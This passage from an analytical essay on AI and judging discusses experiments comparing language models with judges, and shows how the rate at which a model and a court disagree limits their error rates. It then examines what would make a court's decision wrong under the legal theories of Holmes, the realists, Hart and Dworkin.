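Posner and Saran are not sure that the judges who chose the accident state's law were wrong. South Dakota's standard comes from the Restatement of Conflict of Laws, an influential summary of legal principles. Under it, judges consider where the injury happened, where the conduct that caused it took place, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. According to a comment in the Restatement, when both parties live in one state, "it would seem" that this state is likely to have the strongest connection. Klerman and Spamann argue that South Dakota's courts have in practice turned this into a rule, but Posner and Saran think the standard still lets a judge choose the accident state's law for good reasons.

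If they are right, the South Dakota results can't be used to count errors, which leaves only the 13 judges in Wyoming. Ten of them were correct. Two of the other three relied on an exception that allows a court to refuse another state's law on grounds of public policy. If that exception was available to them, only one of the 13 judges made a plain mistake. GPT-5 would still have a perfect score, but the judges' score would be nearly as high.

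That interpretation is probably too generous to the judges. Posner and Saran read the explanations of the 26 judges who departed from the answer key in South Dakota, and 14 of them had reasoned that the two friends lived in different states. This was true by the time of the lawsuit, because Rodgers had moved, but the legal test depends on where they lived when the accident happened. These 14 judges misapplied the standard, regardless of any discretion it might have given them.

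Ordinary confusion under time pressure seems a better explanation for about half of the departures than judges using Rodgers's move as an excuse to avoid the cap. The mistake appears in nine of the 17 decisions that wrongly avoided the cap and in five of the nine that wrongly applied it, about half in each group. If judges were using it as an excuse, it should be much more common in the decisions that avoided the cap. There are too few decisions for this to be conclusive.

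GPT-4o made the same mistake. All 21 of its wrong answers came in cases where South Dakota's standard required the cap, and in 12 of them it relied on where the friends lived after the move. In seven, its reasoning included Nebraska's lack of a cap. None of the 17 judges who made the same wrong choice reported considering the cap.

### Does following the rule make a better judge?

The war-crimes experiment gives fairly good evidence that the defendant's character changed some judges' votes. Those votes were errors only if his character was legally irrelevant, as Spamann and Klöhn stipulated. Posner and Saran point out that a judge could arguably treat remorse as a clue to what the defendant had intended, although none of the judges gave that reason. Because each judge decided only one version of the case, nobody can tell which of the seven who reversed for Horvat would have affirmed for Vuković,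 or which particular decisions were wrong.

The judges are even harder to fault for not responding to the precedent, because it was persuasive and not binding. A judge who read the statute and concluded that it didn't require specific direction could properly affirm regardless of which precedent was in the file. The experiment would record her as unmoved by the law, even though she was following it as she understood it.

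Posner and Saran rejected the possibility that GPT-4o was a better judge than the humans. Their main argument is that GPT-4o decided like law students, and hardly anyone believes that students make better judges than professionals. But students could be better at one part of the job and much worse at the rest. They have recently spent years learning to apply precedents to invented facts, but they have no experience of running a trial or seeing how their rulings affect people. Judges may learn from experience when a rule will cause injustice, but they may also learn to trust their reactions to a defendant too much. GPT-4o's similarity to students isn't enough to establish which of these explains why the judges decided the war-crimes appeal differently.

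*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* includes a summary of Posner and Saran's study that Anthropic's Claude drafted and the two lightly edited. The summary goes further, arguing that because experienced judges often depart from strict rules, such departures are probably "essential features" of judging and not flaws. But the fact that judges often depart from rules is weak evidence that they should. The car-accident experiment also counts against the argument, since about half of the South Dakota departures involved a mistake about the relevant date.

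For contrast, Posner and Saran cite a 2018 study of bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. A statistical model predicted that risk better than the judges did, and its designers estimated that using it could cut jailing by about 42 percent with no increase in crime. Bail decisions can be checked against whether defendants return to court, but no later event provides a similar check on the decision in an appeal about specific direction.

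The experiments are also much simpler than real appeals. In *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, Holste and Spamann (2025) argue that we can plausibly learn about real judging only from fairly realistic experiments, particularly ones with real judges. These two experiments meet that standard better than most, but the judges had no clerks or colleagues to consult and less than an hour to decide. In the car-accident case, the researchers had already narrowed the dispute to one question with two possible answers, and one side's brief always argued for the answer they counted as correct. In a real appeal, much of the difficulty is in finding the question that matters in a long record, or in choosing between precedents that support different outcomes.

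GPT-5's 200 runs all addressed the same legal problem. They show that it can apply these two doctrines reliably when both sides have set out the arguments, and 2,000 more runs would add little to that. We would learn much more from a different appeal with a messier record. Posner and Saran say they are now working on real cases, where no experimenter has fixed the correct answer in advance.

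## What a rate of disagreement implies about errors

A researcher can count how often a model and a court disagree, but not how often either is wrong, because real appeals come with no independent record of the right answers. The disagreement rate still limits what their error rates can be. To see how, suppose that every appeal has exactly one right answer, "affirm" or "reverse" (legal theorists dispute whether it always does).

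### Adding up the errors

When the model and the court disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong. The model's errors are therefore the disagreements in which the court was right, plus the cases in which both were wrong. The court's errors are the other disagreements, plus the same shared errors. Adding the two error rates counts each disagreement once and each shared error twice:

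m + c = D + 2b,

where m is the model's error rate, c is the court's, D is the disagreement rate and b is the share of cases in which both are wrong.

Unikowsky found that Claude disagreed with the court in ten of 37 cases, or 27 percent. If Claude and the court were never wrong in the same case, their error rates add up to 27 percent. Claude may have made all of those errors, the court may have made all of them, or each may have made some. If both were wrong in 5 percent of cases, the sum rises to 37 percent, and Claude's error rate could be anything from 5 to 32 percent.

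The model's and the court's error rates must add up to at least 27 percent, but the disagreement rate doesn't determine how that total divides between them. It also doesn't usefully limit how high the total could be, because the model and the court could in principle both be wrong in all of the 73 percent of cases where they agree. However, the two error rates can't differ by more than 27 percentage points, because cases where both are wrong count equally toward each rate.

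Counting every mismatch as the model's error means setting c to zero, which is reasonable in some fields. Baseball umpires get about 8 percent of ball and strike calls wrong, according to Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, and people can count those errors because even critics of the radar tracking system accept that it is more accurate than an umpire. Appeals have no similarly accepted standard for identifying errors.

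### Assuming an error rate for the court

Suppose the court is wrong in 10 percent of appeals. The identity then gives a model error rate of m = 17% + 2b, where b is the share of appeals that both the model and the court get wrong. That share can't exceed the court's 10 percent, so the model's error rate lies between 17 and 37 percent.

Getting a single figure requires an assumption about b. The simplest is that the errors are independent, so that the model is no more likely to go wrong in a case the court got wrong than in any other. Then b = mc, and

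m = (D − c) / (1 − 2c) = 0.17 / 0.80 = 0.21.

If the court errs in 10 percent of appeals, the model errs in about 21 percent, and the court is wrong in 29 percent of the cases where the two disagree. Both results depend heavily on the assumed 10 percent. If the court's error rate were 5 percent, the model's would be 24 percent, and if the court's were 20 percent, the model's would be 12 percent.

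Independence is also a stronger assumption than it sounds. Suppose that 80 percent of appeals should fail, and that the court and the model each get 5 percent of those wrong. Both find it harder to recognise the appeals that should succeed, and each gets 30 percent of those wrong. Overall, each errs in 10 percent of appeals. Even if their errors are unrelated within each group, both are wrong in

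0.80 × 0.05² + 0.20 × 0.30² = 0.02,

or 2 percent of all appeals, which is twice the 1 percent that multiplying their overall error rates would give. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) criticises earlier work for confusing these two kinds of independence. The example isn't far-fetched, since Posner and Saran suspected GPT-4o of leaning towards affirming. If a court leans the same way, the two will tend to miss the same meritorious appeals.

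### When the errors are related

The general formula for shared errors adds a term for correlation:

b = mc + ρ √[m(1 − m) c(1 − c)].

Here ρ is the correlation between the model's errors and the court's. It is zero if the errors are unrelated and positive if the model and the court tend to err in the same cases. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses a formula of this form to calculate how often two AI models will accept the same false claim. The table applies the formula to a disagreement rate of 27 percent and a court that errs in 10 percent of appeals.

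| Correlation | Both wrong | Model's error rate | Share of mismatches in which the court erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 (lowest possible) | 0% | 17% | 37% |
| 0 | 2% | 21% | 29% |
| 0.17 | 5% | 27% | 19% |
| 0.30 | 7% | 32% | 10% |
| 0.43 (highest possible) | 10% | 37% | 0% |

The disagreement rate is the same in every row. In the last row, the model repeats all of the court's errors and errs in another 27% of cases, so a lawyer who searched the disagreements for judicial errors would find none.

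In the middle row, the model's accuracy equals its agreement rate of 73 percent. The two are equal whenever the model shares exactly half of the court's errors. Agreement understates accuracy when the model shares fewer than half of those errors and overstates it when the model shares more. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives a small example in which two classifiers each mislabel two of four items and have one mistake in common. They agree on two of the four items, so their agreement rate and the accuracy of each are both 50 percent.

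A language model's errors are likely to be positively correlated with a court's. The model learned much of its law from judicial opinions, including mistaken ones. If judges have misread a statute for thirty years, most of what lawyers have written about it will repeat the misreading. The model and the court also work from the same briefs, so a misleading brief can lead both to the same error. The correlation is likely to be even stronger for a model trained to forecast a court's rulings, because its training rewards it for reproducing the court's errors.

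Nobody can measure this correlation directly without knowing the right answers, but researchers have measured it between pairs of models on questions with an answer key. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on simple true-or-false claims and found a correlation of about 0.25 between the errors in their text answers.

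Models also tend to make the same errors on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. On questions that models got wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. The majority answer was right on 84 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. If the errors had been independent, a majority of 15 models with the same average accuracy would have been right about 98 percent of the time. Some of the overlap comes from the test itself, since a few questions depended on a document that no model had received.

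Two models are probably more alike than a model and a panel of judges, so these figures are only a loose guide to the correlation in appeals. They apply more directly when someone uses a second model to settle a disagreement between the first model and the court. If the second model agrees with the first, that is weak evidence that the court was wrong, because both models may have learned the same mistake. In one comparison by Gorbett and colleagues, based on the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced the rate at which both accepted a false claim only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent.

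High agreement with a court can also be a bad sign. If the court errs in 10 percent of appeals, a model that never errs will disagree with it in those 10 percent. Scoring by agreement would rank that model below one that copies every decision, including the mistakes. Kim and colleagues observed a similar distortion when they used one model's answers as the key for grading others. Models less accurate than the grader scored too high, because some of their wrong answers matched its own, and more accurate models scored too low.

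Researchers can detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave pairs of models a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72." If both models accept both statements, they must share at least one error. Researchers could test two models on an appeal in the same way, by asking each model in separate sessions whether the court should affirm and whether it should reverse. The check misses any error that both models make consistently, and it can't include the court, which rules only once.

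### More than two possible outcomes

Courts can also vacate, remand or affirm in part, so the model and the court can disagree and both be wrong. For example, the court may affirm and the model's answer may be to reverse outright, when the right course is to vacate the decision and remand for new findings of fact. Showing that the court was wrong in a mismatch is therefore not enough to show that the model was right, as it would be if there were only two possible outcomes.

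The identity becomes

m + c = D + 2s + d,

where s is the share of cases in which both give the same wrong answer and d is the share in which they give different wrong answers. The second kind counts only once on top of D because it is already part of the disagreement rate.

If a model and a court disagree in 27 percent of cases and are both wrong in 5 percent, their error rates add up to 37 percent when their wrong answers always match and 32 percent when they never do. If the wrong answers match 60 percent of the time, as in Kim and colleagues' questions, the sum is 35 percent. The sum cannot be lower than the 27 percent disagreement rate, however often the wrong answers match. At the same disagreement rate, if the court errs in 10 percent of appeals, its errors are independent of the model's, and half of the shared errors match, the model's error rate is 20 percent. It would be 21 percent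 if all the shared errors matched.

That adjustment is small, but D can change a great deal depending on how outcomes are categorized. A researcher who records "vacate and remand" separately from "reverse" will find more disagreements, as the three platforms' forecasts in *Chatrie* illustrate. An error rate calculated from D applies only to the outcome categories used to measure D.

### Juries, asylum judges and skin tests

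Researchers in other fields have also had to compare two fallible decision-makers without knowing the correct decisions. Spencer (2007), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, used the rate at which judges agreed with juries to estimate how often juries are right, without assuming that the judges were correct. The data came from two surveys in which trial judges said how they would have decided cases that went to a jury. In a survey of more than 3,500 criminal trials from the 1950s, judge and jury agreed 80 percent of the time, leaving out hung juries. In 290 trials from 2000 and 2001, they agreed 77 percent of the time. Given how often judges and juries convicted, chance alone would have produced 62 percent agreement in each survey.

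The simplest version of the estimate assumes that judge and jury are equally accurate and err independently. If each has an error rate of e, the identity becomes 2e = D + 2e², and so

e = ½ [1 − √(1 − 2D)].

This gives the juries an error rate of 13 percent in the newer trials and 11 percent in the older ones. The equation has a second solution, in which judge and jury are both wrong in most cases, and the agreement rate can't rule it out. Spencer chose the more favourable solution, knowing it might overstate the juries' accuracy.

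The 87 and 89 percent are upper limits on jury accuracy if judges are at least as accurate as juries on average and the errors of judges and juries are either unrelated or positively related. If judges were 10 points more accurate than juries, the estimate for juries in the newer trials would fall to 82 percent. A more elaborate model, which used judges' and jurors' ratings of the evidence, gave an estimate of 83 to 85 percent. One version also suggested that juries convicted about a quarter of the defendants who should have been acquitted, with a standard error of 7 points. The newer trials were not a representative sample, so none of these figures describes juries in general.

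For a model and a court, the second condition is plausible because their errors are likely to overlap. The first is a problem. Judges know more law than jurors and sometimes see more evidence, but lawyers have no agreed view on whether language models or appeal courts are more accurate. Without one, the formula still gives a minimum error rate for the less accurate of the two, but it doesn't show which one that is. At 27 percent disagreement, the minimum is 16 percent, compared with 13.5 percent if we assume nothing about how the errors are related. With only 37 cases, the true disagreement rate could be anywhere from 15 to 43 percent, which puts the minimum between 8 and 31 percent.

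In *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, Fischman (2014) dropped the assumption that every case has one right answer and defined three quantities. Inconsistency is the chance that two judges would decide a randomly chosen case differently. Indeterminacy is the share of cases in which the law doesn't require a particular result. Error is the share of cases in which a judge departs from the result the law requires.

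Consistency and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Fischman imagines a court with two judges who decide every case wrongly and in the same way. Adding a third judge who is always right makes the court less consistent but more accurate.

Fischman's method uses courts that assign each case at random to a single judge, so all judges receive a similar mix. Suppose seven judges rule for the applicant in 10, 20, 25, 30, 35, 50 and 60 percent of their cases. If the correct success rate were exactly 30 percent, the judge at 60 percent would have to be wrong in at least 30 percent of cases, and the judge at 10 percent in at least 20 percent. The average of these gaps for all seven judges is 12.9 percent. Any other correct success rate would give an average at least as large, so if every case has one right answer, at least 12.9 percent of the decisions are wrong. The strictest and most lenient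 judges are 50 points apart, so all the decisions could be right only if the law left at least half of the cases open.

In a working draft of the article, Fischman applied this to 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants in New York's immigration court in 2003. One judge granted 2 percent of claims and another granted 89 percent. If every claim had one right answer, the judges decided at least 20 percent of them wrongly. If the law allowed either outcome in 20 percent of claims, they decided at least 10 percent wrongly. They could have made no errors only if the law allowed either outcome in at least 84 percent of claims.

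These results need no assumption about whether the judges' errors are independent, which is a great advantage over Spencer's method. But they require random assignment and judges who don't influence one another. All nine justices hear nearly every US Supreme Court case, so there is no random assignment. The federal courts of appeals select panels at random, but the judges on a panel deliberate, and their published opinions bind later panels. *Inferring Individual Preferences from Group Decisions* deals with panels that publish only a joint decision. It found that in Swiss asylum appeals, which three judges decide together, the presiding judge's view alone determined the result in 45 percent of cases. *Jackpot Justice?* (Copus and Hübert, 2023) measured inconsistency in appeals to the Ninth and Second Circuits.

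Comparing a model with a court has an advantage over using Fischman's asylum data, because the researcher can see both decisions in each case. From success rates alone, a researcher can only put limits on how often two judges disagree. In the 2000 to 2009 terms, for example, Justice Thomas voted in a liberal direction 29 percent of the time and Justice Ginsburg 62 percent. With those rates, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33 to 91 percent of cases, and they actually disagreed in 41 percent.

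Fischman's allowance for open cases also carries over to the identity. A mismatch in an appeal with two lawful answers isn't an error by anyone, so

m + c ≥ D − I,

where I is the share of appeals that the law leaves open. At 27 percent disagreement, if 10 percent of appeals are open, the two error rates still add up to at least 17 percent. Model and court can both be free of error only if at least 27 percent are open.

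A method from medical testing can estimate both error rates separately, but it requires stronger assumptions. In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) considered a new test that doctors can check only against an older, imperfect one. Treating the older test as correct inflates the new test's apparent errors. They mention computer diagnosis as an example because researchers had graded it against a physician's diagnosis.

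Hui and Walter solve this by giving both tests to two populations with different disease rates. Each population gives four counts (both tests positive, both negative, and two kinds of disagreement), and three of these are free to vary once the total is fixed, which makes six pieces of information in all. Suppose each test has the same error rates in both populations, and the two tests err independently among people who are ill and among people who are not. Then there are six unknowns: the disease rate in each population, and a false-positive and a false-negative rate for each test. Six equations can determine all six. As in Spencer's case, a mirror-image solution also fits, and Hui and Walter exclude it by assuming that the older test is better than chance.

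Hui and Walter tried their method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. They estimated that the Mantoux missed 3.4 percent of infections and the Tine 3.1 percent. Other researchers had given both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis was confirmed by culture, and found that the Mantoux missed 3.0 percent and the Tine 3.3 percent. The estimates are impressively close, particularly since Hui and Walter wrote that it is reasonable to assume independent errors for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, and these were both skin tests. The comparison didn't check the false-positive rates.

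For appeals, the two tests would be the court and the model, and a false positive would be a reversal where the law required the court to affirm. The two populations might be criminal and private civil appeals, if the share that deserves to succeed differs between them. Joseph Gastwirth and Michael Sinclair applied the method to judge and jury verdicts, with burglary and car theft cases as the two populations. According to Spencer, they estimated that judges were more accurate than juries by 17 points in burglary cases and 15 in car theft cases.

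Neither assumption is safe for a model and a court. The model or the court may well be worse at criminal appeals than at contract disputes. Their errors are also likely to be correlated, which is a more serious problem because the method counts shared mistakes as correct answers. Spencer cites a 1985 proof by Pamela Vacek that positively correlated errors make both tests look more accurate than they are. If a model reproduced all of a court's rulings, Hui and Walter's equations would put both error rates at zero, even if some of those rulings were wrong.

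Hui and Walter also tested a simpler approach, treating the older test as correct but measuring the new test's false positives only where the disease is rare. In the school district, this gave a false positive rate of 1.7 percent for the Tine test, close to the 1.6 percent from the full method. A researcher could similarly test a model on a category of appeals that almost always lack merit, where nearly every reversal it predicted would be a mistake. But the researcher couldn't use the court's low reversal rate to establish that those appeals lack merit, because a court that wrongly rejected good appeals would also have a low rate.

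## What would make a court's decision wrong: theories of law

Fischman's bound on errors includes I, the share of appeals whose outcome the law does not settle. Nobody can find that share by counting outcomes, because it depends on what makes a decision legally right. The main theories of law differ on this, most of all for final courts, whose mistakes no higher court can correct.

An invented appeal helps to compare these theories. A state law says that a landlord must "return" a tenant's deposit within 30 days of the tenant moving out or pay double. A landlord mails a check on day 29, and it arrives on day 33. No court in the state has decided whether mailing a deposit counts as returning it. But the state supreme court has held that a tenant who mails the rent by the due date has paid on time.

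The lower courts rule for the tenant, and the landlord appeals. A language model given the briefs generates an opinion affirming the ruling, on the grounds that money isn't returned until the tenant has it and that the legislature set a deadline because tenants need the deposit for their next home. The state supreme court reverses, five votes to two, citing the rent case. Its decision is final, because the US Supreme Court doesn't review a state court's reading of purely state law.

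### Holmes: law as a forecast

Oliver Wendell Holmes was a judge on Massachusetts's highest court when he gave the lecture that became *The Path of the Law* (1897). By "the law" he meant "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He asked his audience to look at law as a bad man would, someone who doesn't care about morality but wants to stay out of jail and keep his money. For that man, a duty to keep a contract is only a prediction that he will have to pay damages if he breaks it. Holmes thought legal rules were a way of storing such predictions. A lawyer leaves out the fact that a client wore a white hat when making a contract because the hat won't affect what the court does.

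This is a sensible way for a lawyer to think. If the landlord calls on day 28 to ask whether mailing the check is enough, he wants to know what a court would decide. Some lower courts also have reason to think this way. When a federal court applies unsettled state law, it tries to predict what the state's highest court would hold. But a lower court can't always rule as it expects the higher court to rule. The US Supreme Court has told lower courts to follow its directly applicable precedents, even if later decisions have undermined them, and to leave overruling them to the justices.

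The forecast doesn't help the seven judges of the state supreme court decide the case. Suppose each of them votes for whichever side they expect the court to favor. If they all expect the landlord to win, he wins unanimously, and the same is true of the tenant. Either prediction would be correct if all the judges shared it, so neither gives a judge any reason to prefer one side.

H. L. A. Hart concluded in "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), that a private person's statement of the law may be a prediction of what courts will do, but a court's own statement of a rule can't be.

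Holmes told judges to weigh the social advantages of the rules they made, not to predict their own decisions. He thought they had neglected this weighing, and he complained that even the highest courts had sometimes "floundered" for lack of clear ideas. So he could have called the deposit ruling muddled or bad policy. But his definition of law makes it hard to say that the court got the law wrong, since the best forecast is now that a court will accept mailing as enough for the next late deposit.

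### Realism: when the rules leave the result open

The legal realists, a group of mostly American scholars in the early twentieth century, developed Holmes's distrust of logic. Holmes had made fun of the idea that dissenting judges must have got their sums wrong. He wrote that you can give any conclusion a logical form, but that the conclusion rests on a judgment about competing policies that the judge may not be aware of making. In the deposit case, the judges are really deciding which comparison to use. The majority can reason that a deposit is a payment and that people pay when they mail the check, while the dissenters can reason just as logically that returning a thing means getting it back to its owner.

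Realists claimed that judges respond to more than legal rules, and also that the rules leave some cases open. Experiments such as the war-crimes appeal can test the first claim, but evidence for it isn't necessarily evidence for the second. A judge who favours a likeable defendant against a clear rule has failed to follow a rule that settled the case.

Legal realists claim that rules often allow either result. If that is true of the deposit law, neither the court nor the model made a legal mistake. A realist could still object that the ruling will leave tenants short of money, or investigate why five judges found the landlord's comparison more natural.

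Some realists went further. Hart quotes Karl Llewellyn, one of the best known, as saying that apart from helping to predict judges, rules are only "pretty playthings". Hart replied that a country can't have courts without rules, because rules determine who is a judge and whose rulings count. He also thought many sceptics expected too much of rules. If you break a promise to visit a friend so that you can stay with someone who is dangerously ill, you have found an exception that nobody listed in advance, but you were still bound by a rule about keeping promises.

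Realists also emphasised that judges often reach a decision by hunch and find the reasons later. Hart answered that a chess player who moves a piece correctly without thinking about the rules is still following them, because she would cite them if challenged and would object if her opponent broke them. A baby who happens to push a piece to a permitted square isn't following the rules. So if a judge decided the deposit case in ten seconds, that wouldn't show that the law had no influence on her.

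### Hart: final but not infallible

Hart himself thought that most rules have a settled core and an uncertain edge, which he called their open texture. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly bans cars, but it is less clear whether it bans a child's electric toy car. This is partly because the people who wrote the rule couldn't foresee everything that might turn up in a park. They also hadn't decided how much peace and quiet to give up for children's play, because the question had never arisen, so a judge has to choose when it does.

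That choice isn't supposed to be arbitrary. Shaw, in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, describes a paper Hart wrote at Harvard in 1956 that placed discretion between arbitrary choice and the mechanical application of a rule. A judge exercising discretion should give reasons and accept constraints. If the state supreme court had tossed a coin over the deposit, it would have decided badly even though either result was open to it.

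"Return" also has a settled core. A landlord who leaves the check in a drawer until day 45 has not returned the deposit within 30 days. A court that excused him would be wrong about the law, although the tenant would still lose. Hart would probably have put the check mailed on day 29 at the uncertain edge of the word's meaning, where the court chose one permissible answer and the model predicted another.

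Hart used an imagined game to explain how a final decision can be wrong. The players first keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule. Then they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. If the scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts. But the scoring rule hasn't changed, and the scorer still has a duty to apply it. Hart contrasted this with "scorer's discretion", a game in which the scorer couldn't make a mistake because the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses to say.

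A player who says "that wasn't a run" is applying the rule, as the scorer should be. Hart thought it absurd to treat the statement as a failed prediction of the scorer's ruling. Like the player's statement, the model's decision in the deposit case has no effect on the result, and differing from the court's ruling doesn't make it wrong.

Hart accepted that a game can survive only a limited number of bad rulings. If scorers regularly ignore the rule and everyone goes along with it, they are playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion". The same could happen to a legal system. Its rules exist because judges generally follow them and criticise colleagues who don't, so a court can be wrong in some cases, but not in nearly all of them for decades while everyone accepts the results.

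In *Brown v. Allen* (1953), Justice Robert Jackson wrote of the US Supreme Court that "we are infallible only because we are final". In context, he seems to have meant that the Court prevails because of its position and not because it reasons better, though the line taken alone sounds like a description of scorer's discretion. He had just said that reversal by a higher court doesn't prove that justice has been better done, and that a super-Supreme Court would reverse a substantial proportion of his Court's reversals of state courts. Hart could have agreed with all of this except the word "infallible". Adding another court wouldn't solve the problem, since its rulings would also be final without being infallible.

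Hart's account is weakest in locating the border between core and edge. Posner and Saran disagree with Klerman and Spamann about whether South Dakota's standard for car accidents required one answer or left judges a choice, and Hart's theory can't settle which side is right. His main clue is whether people who know the law generally agree on how to apply the words. By that measure, a good argument from a model proves little in a case that divides competent lawyers, because each side can have a good argument.

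### Dworkin: a right answer in hard cases

Ronald Dworkin argued in *The Model of Rules* (1967) that law contains principles as well as rules and that judges are bound by both, so the law still binds them when no rule settles the case. In *Natural Law Revisited* (1982), he explained how judges should use both by comparing the law to a novel in which each chapter has a different author.

A judge deciding a case is somewhat like a writer who receives the opening chapters of *A Christmas Carol* and has to write the next one. The writer could treat Scrooge as a man born wicked or as a good man whom society has corrupted. The reading has to fit the existing chapters, and if both readings fit, the writer chooses the one that makes the better novel. The judge's reading likewise has to fit the statutes and past decisions, but the judge looks for the principles that justify them best as a matter of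 political morality.

At least two principles would explain the rent case. One is that neither party to a lease should suffer because the mail is slow. The other is that the law protects tenants, usually the poorer side, from losing their homes or their money over a missed deadline. Both principles excuse the tenant who mailed the rent on time, but for the deposit, the first favours the landlord and the second favours the tenant. In Dworkin's view, a judge has to ask which principle better justifies the state's law, and that question has an answer even if people never agree on it.

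The five judges could therefore be wrong and the model right, or the reverse. If the model had agreed with the court, both could still have been wrong, even if every lawyer in the state agreed with them. But the theory doesn't let judges dismiss whichever precedents they dislike. Suppose the court had also held that a landlord's eviction notice takes effect on mailing. Someone who favours the tenant-protection principle would have to call that decision a mistake. Dworkin accepted that an interpretation could treat a few decisions as mistakes, but each one weakens it. He said that a judge who believes in consumers' rights can't claim to find them in a long, unbroken line of decisions for manufacturers.

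One objection is that this moves the disagreement into political morality, where it is no easier to resolve. Dworkin accepted that two conscientious judges could interpret the same decisions differently because they held different moral views, but he didn't think this made both of them right. A judge who works through the arguments and decides for the tenant believes that this is the better answer, and there can be a better answer even if nobody can prove it. Hart's supporters can reply that the judge may believe this and still have made a choice. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* defends the view that judges create law at the edges of rules without playing a game of scorer's discretion.

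The two philosophers disagreed less than this suggests. In a *Postscript* published after his death, Hart wrote that a legal system can make moral values part of its test for valid law, as the United States does in its constitution. In such a system, a court could be legally wrong for ignoring a moral standard. The remaining dispute is about cases where neither the rules nor the standards give a clear answer.

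### One appeal under four theories

| View | Can the court be wrong? | Can the model be right? | What would count as evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holmes | Not about what the law now is, though it can be muddled or choose bad policy | On policy, yes; as a forecast, its answer would have missed | Later rulings for the forecast, and effects on landlords and tenants for the policy |
| Legal realism | Not legally, if the rules allowed either result; it can still be unwise | Its answer was as available as the court's | What influenced the judges, and what happened to tenants afterwards |
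| Hart | Probably not here; yes, if it had excused a check mailed on day 45 | Its answer was permissible but not required | How lawyers and judges use "return", and whether they broadly agree |
| Dworkin | Yes, although the case is hard | Yes | Which principle fits the statute and precedents and justifies them better |

If the landlord had mailed the check on day 45, much of this disagreement would disappear. Hart and Dworkin would both call a ruling for him wrong, and so would any realist who accepts that rules settle easy cases. The choice of theory therefore matters less for routine appeals than for a supreme court that picks its cases because lower courts disagreed about them.

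It also changes what a disagreement rate implies. For Dworkin, I is zero or very close to it, so in almost every case where Claude and the Supreme Court differed, at least one of them was wrong. A realist who thinks the law left all of those cases open can conclude that both may have made no errors.

### Does overruling show that the earlier decision was wrong?

Suppose that ten years later the state supreme court overrules its deposit decision and holds that the tenant must have the money by day 30. Under Holmes's or Hart's theory, this would not prove that the model was right. Holmes would say only that the forecast has changed, while Hart would accept that the two courts may have made different lawful choices.

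On Dworkin's theory, the first decision could have been right when the judges made it and wrong by the time they overruled it, although overruling usually means treating an old decision as a mistake. This is possible because the record that judges must interpret grows. If the court spends those ten years protecting tenants in other disputes, the tenant's reading may fit the law much better at the end than it did at the beginning.

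In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the US Supreme Court allowed states to segregate railway cars by race, and in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) it rejected segregation in public schools. According to Stiglitz, Thurgood Marshall, who argued for the schoolchildren, had doubted that a majority of the justices would overrule *Plessy*, and a predictive model would probably have predicted that he would lose. That prediction would have been wrong, but it could still have accurately summarized the Court's record up to then.

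The opinion in *Brown* relied partly on the importance that public education had gained and on newer psychological research. Those reasons don't depend on *Plessy* having been wrong in 1896. Justice John Marshall Harlan's dissent in *Plessy* gives much better grounds for thinking that it was, because he argued from constitutional amendments already in force. His argument was as good in 1896 as in 1954, and would have been just as good if *Brown* had gone the other way.

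A court sometimes says that its earlier decision was wrong from the start, as the Supreme Court did in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003) about its 1986 ruling that let states punish gay sex. But the later judges are as fallible as the earlier ones, so their decision to overrule may be wrong.

A court's quick change of position is more informative than a slow one, because society and the surrounding law have had less time to change. The Yugoslavia tribunal rejected the "specific direction" requirement less than a year after relying on it to acquit Perišić, though his acquittal stood. Either the law was open on that point or at least one group of judges misread it. But even a quick change may only mean that different judges heard the later case.

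### Does unpredictability show discretion?

Stiglitz uses his forecasts to ask which areas of law guide people well. He suggests that "arbitrary discretion" may govern areas that are hard to predict, while predictable areas may give people a clear idea of how to behave. In his test term, criminal procedure was the hardest area to predict, and cases on judicial power, civil rights and due process were among the easiest. He connects the less predictable areas with Hart's concept of open texture.

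The evidence that the areas differ in predictability is weak. If criminal procedure and judicial power were equally predictable, a gap as unusual as the one in his small sample would still occur by chance about one time in seven. That figure does not adjust for the fact that anyone comparing several areas will notice the extremes.

Stiglitz discusses two other explanations. The first is that the model may be less capable in some areas of law, just as AI systems have written worse code in Stata, a less popular statistical language, than in Python. He thinks this unlikely for a large model trained on nearly every kind of law, and suggests checking its calibration in each area once there are enough cases. The second is that people facing prison will pursue weak claims that a company would drop. The criminal cases that reach the Court may then raise every small ambiguity in otherwise clear rules.

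He answers the second explanation by saying that we should demand more predictability where more is at stake. For example, it matters much more who owns the minerals under a field in Pennsylvania than who owns those on Mars. That's a reasonable view of what the law ought to provide. But if defendants' persistence explains the low score, the score is no longer evidence that judges have unusual discretion in criminal cases.

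The difficulty of predicting rulings doesn't show that judges have a free choice. Dworkin thought that hard cases have a right answer that good judges can miss, as strong chess players can miss the best move in a position. Judges' rulings might then be difficult to predict even though none of the judges believed they had a free choice. Hart thought that judges do have a choice in such cases, but even if he is right, it doesn't follow that they choose arbitrarily.

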